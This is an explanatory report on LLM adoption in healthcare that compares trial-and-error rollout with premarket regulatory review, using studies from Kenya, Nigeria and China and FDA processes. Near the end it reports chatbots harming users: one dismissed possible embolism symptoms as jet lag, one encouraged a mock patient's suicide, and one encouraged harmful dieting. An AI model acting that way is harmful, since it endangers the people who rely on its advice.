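# Trial-and-error adoption of large language models in healthcare and the case for regulatory oversight

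## How large language models enter healthcare and which rules they meet

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to a request. Most people first used one through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. LLMs have since spread through healthcare, where they draft doctors' notes, suggest diagnoses, and answer patients who type in their symptoms at home. Most entered healthcare without the review that a new medical device normally needs, and people disagree about whether that is a mistake. Some want companies to try LLMs in real care, learn fast, and fix what goes wrong. Others want safeguards that keep a model reliable and under human control from its design to its retirement.

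### How the models work

An LLM learns statistical relationships between words during training. To answer a request, it computes which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The selection usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much. Setting it to zero should make the program choose the most likely piece every time, but Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* that outputs still vary. They add that a model's performance may drop in real use if it is sensitive to how people phrase their questions. This is a problem in healthcare because clinicians will word their questions differently.

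The same basic procedure can produce an invented drug dose in the same assured prose as a correct one, because nothing in it compares a sentence with the facts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, described the problem in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its outside advisers. A model learns relationships between words, pixels or other elements of its training data, so an answer about a patient may draw on material unrelated to the medical question. Engineers call the resulting false content a hallucination.

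Hospitals had used predictive AI for years before they adopted LLMs. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic records, according to ASTP (2025), the federal office for health information technology. Predictive models classify patients or give each one a risk score, and developers generally build each model for one task. The FDA describes older AI models as generally reproducible, even where nobody can fully explain them. An LLM takes and returns free text on almost any subject, so there is no single right output to check its response against.

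Few healthcare companies train an LLM themselves. They typically build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, and add instructions, medical documents, an interface and perhaps a link to patients' records. One foundation model can support very different products, such as, in the FDA's example, a program that finds tumour tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the pathology report. Building this way is cheap and quick, but it divides knowledge of the product between two companies. The seller of the health product did not choose the training data, which is typically so large that even the foundation model's developer cannot know everything in it. The seller also does not control what the developer changes in later versions, and Ong and colleagues list the effect of such changes among the unknowns.

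### What the products do

The products differ most in how much happens before a clinician looks at the output.

Note-writing tools, often called ambient scribes, have spread fastest. They capture the conversation between clinician and patient and draft the clinical note, which the clinician is supposed to read and correct. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), by Ilana Graetz and a colleague at Emory University, found that 1,744 (62.6%) of the 2,784 US hospitals using records software from Epic, the country's largest vendor, had adopted such a tool by June 2025. The count includes hospitals whose parent health system had installed a scribe or was still installing one, so some may have been counted before their own doctors had used it. After adjustment for other differences, 70% of nonprofit hospitals had a scribe, compared with 29% of for-profit ones, and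 hospitals with stronger finances were more likely to have one.

Researchers who followed five US hospitals for more than two years linked AI scribes to a modest drop in documentation time of 16 minutes a day, or 10%, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*. Health systems are also using AI for other office work. In a 2026 survey covered by Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*, 68% of health systems used AI for note-taking and 36% used it to draft replies to patients' messages. The use of AI to draft replies had grown by 80% in a year.

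A second use is advice to clinicians. A doctor describes a case and the model returns possible diagnoses or treatments; software of this sort, with or without an LLM, is called clinical decision support. Good figures on this use are harder to find. The American Medical Association's release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that over 80% of physicians now use AI professionally, double the share in 2023. The association surveyed 1,692 physicians, who took part voluntarily, in January and February 2026, according to The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption*. The figure includes all professional use, even paperwork, so it doesn't measure how many doctors put a patient's case to an LLM. A survey of 2,174 hospitals gives a slightly closer measure. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end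 of 2025* reports that 31.5% had generative AI (the wider family of models that produce text, images or sound) inside their electronic records in 2024, and that another 24.7% planned to add it within a year.

Patients mostly use the same general-purpose chatbots as everyone else. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 2,480 US adults in May 2026 and found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. In the same poll, 44% had little or no confidence that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot. OpenAI reports that about 230 million people worldwide discuss their health with ChatGPT each week.

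That figure appears in *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which also reports a trial of how such conversations affect care. The researchers gave randomly chosen patients at a large public hospital in China access to an LLM chatbot before their appointments, in an experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits. The chatbot attached warnings to most of what it told patients about medicines, including 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Only 17% of the patients with access used it. Patients with access were still 4.6 percentage points less likely to leave with a prescription (from a base of 87%) and 2.7 points more likely to have a test (from a base of 23%). The researchers do not try to settle whether this was good for the patients. Some of the missing prescriptions may have been needless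 and others may have been needed. But the chatbot changed what doctors prescribed although it could not prescribe, so it is hard to assume that a chatbot is harmless because it only provides information.

Some firms build chatbots specifically for treatment. The London company Limbic offers an AI service that provides cognitive behavioural therapy, according to MedTech Dive.

Other systems can take actions, such as renewing a prescription or, in an example from Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), starting a set of clinical orders. Developers call a system agentic when it plans and carries out several steps by itself, using other software. Unless someone has built in a stop, an error by a system that acts may take effect before anyone has read it, whereas a scribe's error takes effect only if a careless reader lets it through.

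### Who makes the rules

In the United States, the FDA checks the safety and effectiveness of medical devices, including software, but it has authority only over products that meet the legal definition of a device. States license doctors and nurses, and some have begun to pass laws about AI that resembles them. Chen and colleagues note that California's Assembly Bill 489, signed in October 2025, prohibits developers from using words or design features that imply a licensed professional is providing the care.

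In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation covers software with a medical purpose, and the AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including medical AI above the lowest device class. In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees devices, and a product must pass a conformity assessment before it can carry the UK mark. Ong and colleagues compared the US, EU and UK systems and found that they define a device in broadly similar ways but differ more in how they treat software. They judged that the same note-writing tool would fall outside device law in the United States but probably inside it in Britain.

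Regulators can review a product before or after it goes on sale. In premarket review, they check the evidence for a product before its maker may sell it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA's premarket review is more thorough for riskier devices. The agency sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). Class III devices generally need premarket approval, with clinical evidence. Most AI devices so far have been Class II, and their makers have mostly used a less demanding route called 510(k), in which they show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. A device of low or moderate risk with no such predecessor can take the de novo route.

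The FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by these routes since 1995. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found none among them that used generative AI, and MedTech Dive still reported none on the market in September. Generative tools have been adopted in healthcare anyway, partly because US law excludes administrative software and certain decision support from the definition of a device. General-purpose chatbots do not go through premarket review either, and Chen and colleagues describe the caution that developers train into them as a self-imposed substitute for regulation.

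Postmarket monitoring tracks a product's performance and harms once it is in use. Device makers, for example, must report adverse events to the FDA. LLMs make this monitoring harder than it was for older software. The Congressional Research Service observes that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, whereas makers of AI products expect to keep changing them. Monitoring long written output also takes more work. Ong and colleagues note that people have to read long answers to judge them, so a company cannot easily automate the search for a decline in quality. They add that if an AI scribe adds a false detail and the doctor misses it, later notes may repeat it, and by then nobody can tell where it came from.

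The two checks are part of a longer sequence that regulators call the total product life cycle. A company plans the product, gathers data, builds and tunes the model, tests it, deploys it, monitors it in operation and eventually retires it. When a health company builds its product on another firm's foundation model, that firm has already done most of the data gathering and model building, usually without a medical device in mind. A regulator who wants evidence from every stage therefore has to get some of it from a firm that is not applying to sell a medical product.

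### How the dispute took shape

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one ChatGPT launched with, and companies soon began adding it to medical software. That year physicians began to call for oversight designed for LLMs. They argued that these models differ from the AI devices regulators already knew, because one model serves many purposes and its answers change with the conversation. They wanted a separate regulatory category for LLMs and suggested supervising the companies instead of each new version of a model. They were not calling for a halt, and some of them opposed a general moratorium on AI development.

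The FDA publicly discussed how to regulate generative AI devices in November 2024, at the first meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee. Its briefing conceded that a device able to take on diverse and new tasks may have no clear limits, and that without a well-defined purpose the agency would struggle to decide how risky the device is and which requirements apply. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that AdvaMed, the device industry's lobby group, considered the agency's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways. The disagreement has hardly changed since. When the FDA later asked how to monitor AI devices in real use, patients called for stronger reporting and device companies opposed new requirements, according to MedTech Dive.

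Many in the field expected the FDA to issue draft guidance next. On 18 August 2026 it instead published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which explicitly states that it sets no policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) estimates that formal rules could be years away. It cites the precedent of AI devices in general, for which the FDA issued a discussion paper in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the key guidance only years after that. Products will keep entering use in the meantime, so a slow process favours learning by experiment, whether or not anyone chose that approach.

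The disagreement centres on whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty about a product before sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards, a question the agency raises in the paper. The FDA received hundreds of comments on the paper (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Business groups worried about delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said a framework "poorly calibrated, in either direction" could hold up patients' access to useful tools and chill investment (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Groups representing doctors and hospitals were more concerned with who is responsible for the devices' safety and performance. They urged the FDA to give technology companies that responsibility, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held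 accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

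## The argument for learning by trial and error

Trial-and-error adoption means putting a product into real use before anyone has established its value and risks, then correcting or dropping it depending on the results. A hospital that installs a model without evidence and never checks the results is not learning by trial and error, because no error would lead it to change anything.

To patients, trial and error can look much like other ways of using an unproven product in their care. In a quality improvement study, a healthcare organisation changes its own routine care and measures whether the change helped, mostly with records it already keeps. In a randomized trial, researchers choose the outcome that will count as success before they start, then assign the product at random. In a supervised pilot, a regulator lets a named company operate under limits and reporting duties, as Utah has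 done for AI that renews prescriptions.

| | Who decides to start | What they measure | Who may stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial-and-error adoption | The company or hospital | Whatever it chooses to track, often usage and complaints | The same company or hospital |
| Quality improvement study | The organisation that gives the care | Quality of care with and without the change | The organisation's leaders |
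| Randomized trial | Researchers, with an ethics committee's approval | An outcome chosen in advance, in groups that chance has made comparable | The researchers and their sponsor, usually on the advice of an independent safety board |
| Supervised pilot | A regulator and the company together | What the regulator requires the company to report | The regulator |

A single product can move from one row to another. A Kenyan tool for checking clinicians' decisions is an unusually good test of the argument because in under eighteen months it went from a trial-and-error product to a quality improvement study and then a randomized trial.

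### The four premises

People who favour trial and error don't have to think that evidence is unimportant. They can hold that real use is the quickest way to get it. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. A product's value shows only in use.
2. When the product causes errors, somebody notices.
3. The company can undo those errors.
4. The company keeps the lessons and shares them.

If all four premises hold, early release produces better products sooner and with little harm, and a long review beforehand mostly adds delay. They also depend on each other. For instance, a company cannot undo an error that nobody has noticed, however easy its software is to change.

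The claim about value has good support. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that the quality of the models is no longer the main bottleneck. They note that LLMs now often outperform physicians on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or cases), but that this has yet to produce measurable benefits for patients in live care. Some obstacles are hard to foresee in a test. In *评测成绩亮眼，为何医疗大模型还走不进医院*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Lin (林, 2026) quotes Chen Xiuyuan, a thoracic surgeon in Beijing, on AI scribes. When Chen reads a CT report and suspects lung cancer, he doesn't say so aloud, so the scribe has nothing to record. Doctors would have to change how they talk, and Chen says some adapt and others don't.

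Even if all this is true, patients may not have to bear the risk. In shadow deployment, a clinic runs a system on real cases but hides its output from the people giving care. This would expose the gaps in Chen's notes, but it would not show how doctors respond to the output, and much of a tool's value depends on that.

Supporters of trial and error hope that, with many people looking, somebody will notice errors. Penda Health, the Nairobi clinic network that Korom and colleagues studied, gave its clinicians buttons to rate the tool's advice, and they rated about 19,500 responses. The share of bad ratings was about 13% in the first two weeks, while Penda was still revising the tool's instructions, and then stayed between 4% and 7%.

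But people notice some errors much more readily than others, and a patient may be happy with the wrong drug. Korom and colleagues found that 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines went elsewhere for care after a visit, compared with 7.9% of those who received a medicine that a reviewing physician judged inappropriate. The researchers suspect that patients were judging whether they had got the medicine they wanted. A company that relied on dissatisfied patients to reveal its errors would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

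The best reason to think errors can be undone is that software is easy to correct. Penda's tool is largely written instructions to a general-purpose model, so a revision can reach every clinic at once. Clinicians also make every final decision, so bad advice does harm only if they follow it.

However, fixing a fault does not undo any harm it has already caused. Early in Penda's rollout, the most serious alerts did not reliably appear on clinicians' screens. During that period, an infant came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The tool generated several alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them. The infant died. It is not known whether a visible alert would have saved the child, and without the tool there would have been no alert at all. But trial and error is supposed to find and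 fix faults like this one, and any fix came too late for this patient.

Holding a tool back can also cause permanent harm. In the comparison group, where the tool ran in shadow mode, a young adult with chest pain and a racing heart died after the tool had logged several serious alerts that the clinician could not see.

Public trust may be just as hard to restore. Wong Tien-yin, an ophthalmologist at Tsinghua University, told The Wire China that accidents could turn people against LLMs in healthcare and set the technology back "by years, if not a decade".

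Penda both kept and shared its lessons. Korom and colleagues describe the designs that failed as well as the one that worked, and they print the instructions they gave the model, so another clinic network could start from there. But Penda chose to publish. Trial-and-error adoption doesn't require companies to do so, and a company that quietly drops a failed product has little reason to tell its competitors why.

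### How Penda revised its tool

Penda's clinics handle more than 1,000 visits a day. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most patients. In February 2024 Penda gave them the first version of AI Consult, which used an LLM to comment on a patient's record when the clinician pressed a button. Penda's quality team audited 100 cases, found no harmful advice, and rated 85 of the responses four or five out of five. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

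Penda therefore rebuilt the tool to run automatically. In the second version, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, runs a check whenever a clinician finishes a section of the record and moves on. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one offers advice that the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it before continuing.

Getting this to work took many attempts. At first the check ran when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. After Penda moved the check earlier, acknowledging one red alert could set off another. Red alerts also appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda loosened the threshold. The screen showed nothing when everything was fine, which left clinicians waiting for a possible alert, so Penda added the green mark.

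Penda found all of these faults in testing, before the wider rollout, which is some evidence against the idea that only live use reveals faults. Live use did reveal others. Staff who sat in with clinicians found that the advice arrived too late, because the system slowed down when many clinics used it at once. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds.

The more serious discovery was that showing clinicians the alerts made little difference at first. On 30 January 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians and ran it in shadow mode for the rest. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda checked the alerts, found them generally sound, and began to work on the clinicians' habits. Respected colleagues coached them weekly, and clinicians learned how their own rate of unresolved alerts compared with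 their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits in the two groups. To judge the quality of care, 108 physicians read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, from March to mid-April, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In the first month, before the coaching, they had made only 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could have been due to chance. The later improvement did not come from a change in the underlying model. This is the best evidence for trial and error, because anyone who had judged the tool on its first month would have concluded that it did little for diagnosis or treatment.

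The study has weaknesses. OpenAI paid for it, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who read the notes. When two physicians read the same note, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. The physicians never met the patients. The tool encouraged clinicians to write more (about 600 characters per note by the end, against 490 without it), and a fuller note can look like better care. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could have been due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

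### What the randomized trial found

Four days after the first study ended, a randomized trial of almost the same tool began in Penda's clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reported the results in Nature Medicine in June 2026. The trial covered 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics. Researchers randomly assigned each clinical officer to see all their patients either with or without the tool, a design called a cluster-randomized trial.

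The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. An independent board reviewed safety, starting after the first 1,000 patients, and could recommend stopping the trial. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that the tool was outside its remit.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

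After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result reversed, and the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). This is probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group but 9% of those in the control group. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, the raw totals mix the effect of the clinic with the effect of the tool.

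As a result, news accounts of the trial look contradictory. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in failures that was not statistically significant, while the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0%. Neither report establishes a benefit or a harm.

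Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds that they would approve of the diagnosis or the treatment plan were about 70% higher when the clinician had the tool. But the tool hardly changed antibiotic prescribing for fever or the diagnosis of high blood pressure or of malnutrition in children. The researchers attributed none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the tool, though they caution that the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

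Both results can be true because errors in the notes are much more common than treatment failures. The first study's figures imply that reviewers found a treatment error in roughly 57% of visits without the tool, while about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Most of what the reviewers counted as errors therefore did not lead to a failure within two weeks. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out that many illnesses in primary care get better by themselves, so better reasoning by the clinician may make little measurable difference.

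If failures fell in proportion to treatment errors, a 13% reduction would lower the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.75%. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it would probably have missed this smaller fall.

The conditions also differed. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, which had little effect in the first study until Penda began coaching. Many clinicians in the trial's control group had presumably used AI Consult until a few days earlier. If they kept the habits they learned from it, the difference between the groups would shrink.

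A less favourable explanation is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. The trial cannot rule this out, because its reviewers also judged diagnoses and treatment plans from the written record.

### How many patients it takes to see a small benefit

Imagine that the tool really does lower treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.8%. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, 800 fewer patients would fail treatment, which is well worth having at the trial's cost of four cents per patient. The number of patients a trial needs in each group to detect such a change is approximately:

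n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With rates of 0.020 and 0.018, the squared sum is 7.84, the expression in square brackets is 0.0373, and the squared difference is 0.000004, so the trial needs about 73,000 patients per group.

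The same formula gives only about 2,300 for detecting a fall from 2% to 1%. The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so detecting a small effect requires a far larger trial.

Clustering raises the required sample size again, because patients of the same clinician tend to resemble one another and each extra patient adds less information. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying their sample by 1.5, which would raise 73,000 to about 110,000 per group. The trial had fewer than 10,000 people, and Bilal Mateen, who helped lead it, told Michigan Public that about 139,000 would be needed to detect a meaningful difference.

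Defenders of trial and error can fairly reply that only ordinary use can supply that many patients. Penda sees 220,000 in about seven months. But ordinary use will not reveal an effect of this size unless somebody randomizes the rollout and follows the patients up. Without a comparison group, a fall of 0.2 percentage points over a year could just as well come from a mild flu season or a change of staff. Penda would also need a better way to find out what happened to patients, because most gave no answer in its routine follow-up calls.

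The same is true of harm. If the tool raised treatment failure from 2.0% to 2.2%, Penda would have 800 more failures a year. A clinician who saw 400 patients, about as many as each one contributed to the first study, would expect eight failures without the tool and nearly nine with it, a difference no clinician could notice.

Clinicians do notice striking cases. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart, and she heard a murmur that led to the diagnosis of a heart defect. Njeri says she would have missed it otherwise. Her account is good evidence that the tool can help a patient, but it cannot show how often the tool does so or what harm it may do to other patients.

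### What physicians saw in Nigeria

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested whether better notes lead to better care. At two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers interviewed 660 patients and drafted a care plan for each, which they could revise after receiving feedback from an LLM. A physician examined every patient afresh and provided the actual treatment, then rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. A software error spoiled this comparison for the early visits, so the researchers used only the ratings from later visits.

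The health workers said after 95% of visits that the LLM had helped them provide better care, and they changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. They reported an LLM error in only 0.5% of visits, although more than half said in a final survey that it sometimes made errors. They had to write an explanation to report an error, which may have discouraged them from doing so. A company that monitored its product through such reports would have concluded that it almost never made errors.

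The physicians who had examined the patients judged that 64% of the original plans contained some error. The feedback lowered this by only 0.9 percentage points, which chance could explain, since the uncertainty runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 2. At Penda, treatment errors had fallen by about 7 points, and the Nigerian study was probably large enough to detect an improvement of that size. After the feedback, physicians found fewer plans with missing medicines (a drop of 2.5 points from 38%) but more tests that were unlikely to be useful.

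The LLM's feedback led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia, and one was positive. When the researchers offered the test to patients with a broad range of symptoms, 11% were positive, so the LLM was worse than a simple symptom list at choosing whom to test.

Other physicians, at a university and its teaching hospital, then read the notes for 59 of the patients and clearly preferred the revised plans. They found that the share of plans with an error fell by 16 percentage points, whereas the physicians who had met the same patients recorded a fall of 4 points, which chance could explain. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the outside reviewers, who had more training, may have been right to value treatment for high blood pressure, which accounted for much of the disagreement. Alternatively, they suggest, the physicians on site may have known things about the patients that the notes left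 out.

This is a reason to give less weight to Penda's error figures, which also came from people reading notes. It does not refute them, because Penda had spent a year adapting its tool to its clinics and then coached its staff, while the researchers in Kano tested a prototype.

In the Nigerian study, the LLM's advice never affected anyone's treatment, yet the researchers learned how health workers responded to it with real patients in front of them. The workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. So companies can learn at least some of what they hope to learn from release without releasing a product.

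### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

Hospitals in China have adopted LLMs faster and on a larger scale than Penda, with much less measurement. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that anyone could download and run. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the public announcements of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals and found that the first installed DeepSeek on 10 February 2025 and 33 had installed it within a month. Nationwide, at least 300 hospitals were using it for diagnosis and decision support by early March, according to The Star's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* (2025). The Wire China reported that one count had passed 755 hospitals and clinics by May. More hospitals have since begun to develop their own LLMs, according to China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across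 hospitals* (2026).

Local experiments have long been part of Chinese policymaking, and there is a serious case for using them to introduce language models in healthcare. Rural areas are short of doctors, and The Wire China cites research in which as few as a fifth of village clinicians could correctly diagnose unstable angina, a common heart condition. Even an imperfect model might improve on that rate.

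Hospitals can learn from the experiment, however, only if they record what happens and tell others. Jiang and colleagues found 58 DeepSeek installations at 48 of the top 100 hospitals, most commonly to help with diagnosis. Hospitals said they had assessed the model beforehand in 36% of cases, gave results in 22%, and named risks in 9%. None explained how it had assessed the model, so no other hospital could repeat or check the assessment.

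Hospitals that published results reported 90% to 100% accuracy in diagnosis, while independent studies that compared DeepSeek's answers with known diagnoses found 62% to 89%. The tasks differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But none of the 27 studies that Jiang and colleagues found had tested a model that a hospital had installed. Some hospitals may have run careful evaluations and kept them private, in which case only those hospitals learned from them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that hospitals felt pressure to adopt DeepSeek quickly to avoid looking backward, which would also discourage them from publicising failures.

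Favourable accounts mostly concern efficiency. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025) credits the technology with a 40-fold gain in the efficiency of patient follow-up. That could free a great deal of staff time, but the figure doesn't measure whether patients did better.

It is also unclear how much doctors used the models their hospitals had installed. *Application and challenges of DeepSeek in primary care in China* cites a survey in Zhejiang province in which 64% of general practitioners said they actively used DeepSeek. The ChinAI newsletter's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow* takes a more sceptical view of DeepSeek's spread in China. If doctors used the models little, fewer patients would have been exposed to errors, but hospitals would also have learned less.

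Some hospitals did abandon what they had bought. Gu Jinjie, an executive at the technology company Ant Group, told Lin that many hospitals had bought machines with AI models already installed, and that many of these machines ended up idle because the models were too large and cost too much to run. Hospitals see running costs in their bills, but they learn about misdiagnoses only if somebody checks. Of the 48 hospitals, Jiang and colleagues found just one that reported using an evaluation framework to monitor DeepSeek's part in clinical decisions. That hospital, a children's hospital in Shanghai, gave no details.

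## The argument for review before release

People who favour premarket review want somebody other than the seller to examine a product before patients depend on it. Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulation at TU Dresden, and four co-authors made an early case for this in Nature Medicine in 2023. According to TU Dresden's *Dangerous chatbots* (2023), they thought that almost every medical use of an LLM needed regulatory control, and that no LLM of the time had the predictable and verifiable output that medicine requires.

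Companies were already selling apps that gave the public medical advice without regulatory approval when Freyer, Wiest and colleagues published *A future role for health applications of large language models* (2024). The researchers argued that if regulators were afraid to enforce the rules, harm to users would eventually force regulators to act and would damage the prospects of better products. People who want LLMs to succeed in healthcare therefore have a reason to support premarket review.

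Parts of this case are out of date. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that in 2025 Prof Valmed, a tool that helps clinicians search a curated database of guidelines and research, became the first LLM to win EU certification as a moderate-risk device. The article questions how well the tool performs, but the certification shows that at least some LLM products can be approved. Models have also improved greatly since 2023, so advocates of review can no longer assume that they are bad at medicine.

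The argument for review before release can rest on four claims that would hold even for a good model. The maker knows more about the product than the buyer or the patient does. Some harms cannot be undone. Fluent errors are hard to notice. When many sites use one model, the same error can affect them all.

### What buyers and patients cannot check

Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals, advertised a "severe hallucination" rate of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas attorney general's office investigated and alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without a payment.

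A hospital could hardly have checked the company's figure itself. To be 95% confident that the true rate of severe hallucinations was below 1 in 100,000, its staff would have had to compare about 300,000 summaries with the underlying records and find none. A regulator could at least have asked the company how it arrived at the number.

Regulatory clearance does not always close this gap. Curt Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, notes in Stanford HAI's *How Can We Better Regulate Health AI?* (2024) that radiologists could choose among more than 600 cleared algorithms but struggled to tell which would work in their own practice. Buyers know too little about the data behind the algorithms, which often do worse on new groups of patients.

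The maker of a medical product that uses an LLM may not know enough about the model either. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) observes that many open-source LLMs would count as "software of unknown provenance", the term in device standards for a component that somebody else developed. The maker has to analyse such a component, but needs documentation from the model's developer to do so. This weakens the claim that the maker is hiding what it knows, but it leaves another reason for review, since perhaps nobody will investigate the model properly unless a regulator insists.

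The claim also fits badly when a hospital builds a model for its own use, because the maker and the buyer are then the same organisation, although patients still know much less about the model than the hospital's staff do. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he would neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

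### Harm that lasts and errors that nobody sees

Health Tracker: BP Monitor, an app from a Hong Kong company, had an estimated 5 million downloads by June 2024. It offered a chatbot called AI Doctor, which ran on GPT-4 and had no regulatory approval. In *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025) tested it by posing as a user with chest pain, nausea and shortness of breath just after a long flight. These can be signs of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can kill quickly. The chatbot suggested jet lag as the cause and recommended rest, fluids and light exercise. When the researchers described chest pain that got worse on the stairs, it advised making an appointment with a cardiologist, but the physicians who assessed the answer said the user needed immediate care.

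The researchers chose this app as an extreme example and report only three test conversations. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a current one might do better. But a later correction would not help a user who had stayed at home with an embolism. Users' opinions did not give much warning either, since nearly 20,000 reviewers had given the app an average of 4.4 stars out of 5.

Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues argue in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* that regulators should treat LLMs with therapy-like functions as medical devices, citing documented harms that include suicides. *Black Box Warning* describes a GPT-3 chatbot, meant to give emotional support, that encouraged a mock patient to commit suicide when researchers tested it in 2020. It also describes a National Eating Disorder Association chatbot that in 2023 encouraged harmful dieting in real users with a history of disordered eating.

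In the second case, the association's chatbot originally followed fixed rules. The trouble came after someone added AI to it at a late stage, so a review of the original design would have missed the fault.

Delaying release can also do permanent harm, as the death in Penda's comparison group suggests, so the risk of irreversible harm is not enough to settle the choice between review and release. But because some harm can't be undone, the seller's promise to fix problems quickly is worth less for a product that advises people with chest pain than for one that drafts appointment letters.

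Fluent errors weaken that promise further. Onitiu and colleagues imagine a family doctor who gives an LLM a patient's notes and chest X-ray and asks about lung cancer. The model adds symptoms of pneumonia that are not in the notes and uses them to diagnose empyema, a collection of pus around the lung. Everything it writes about pneumonia and empyema is medically correct, but the patient doesn't have pneumonia. People who train the model by rating its answers can penalise false statements about medicine, but they will not catch this error unless they compare the answer with the notes.

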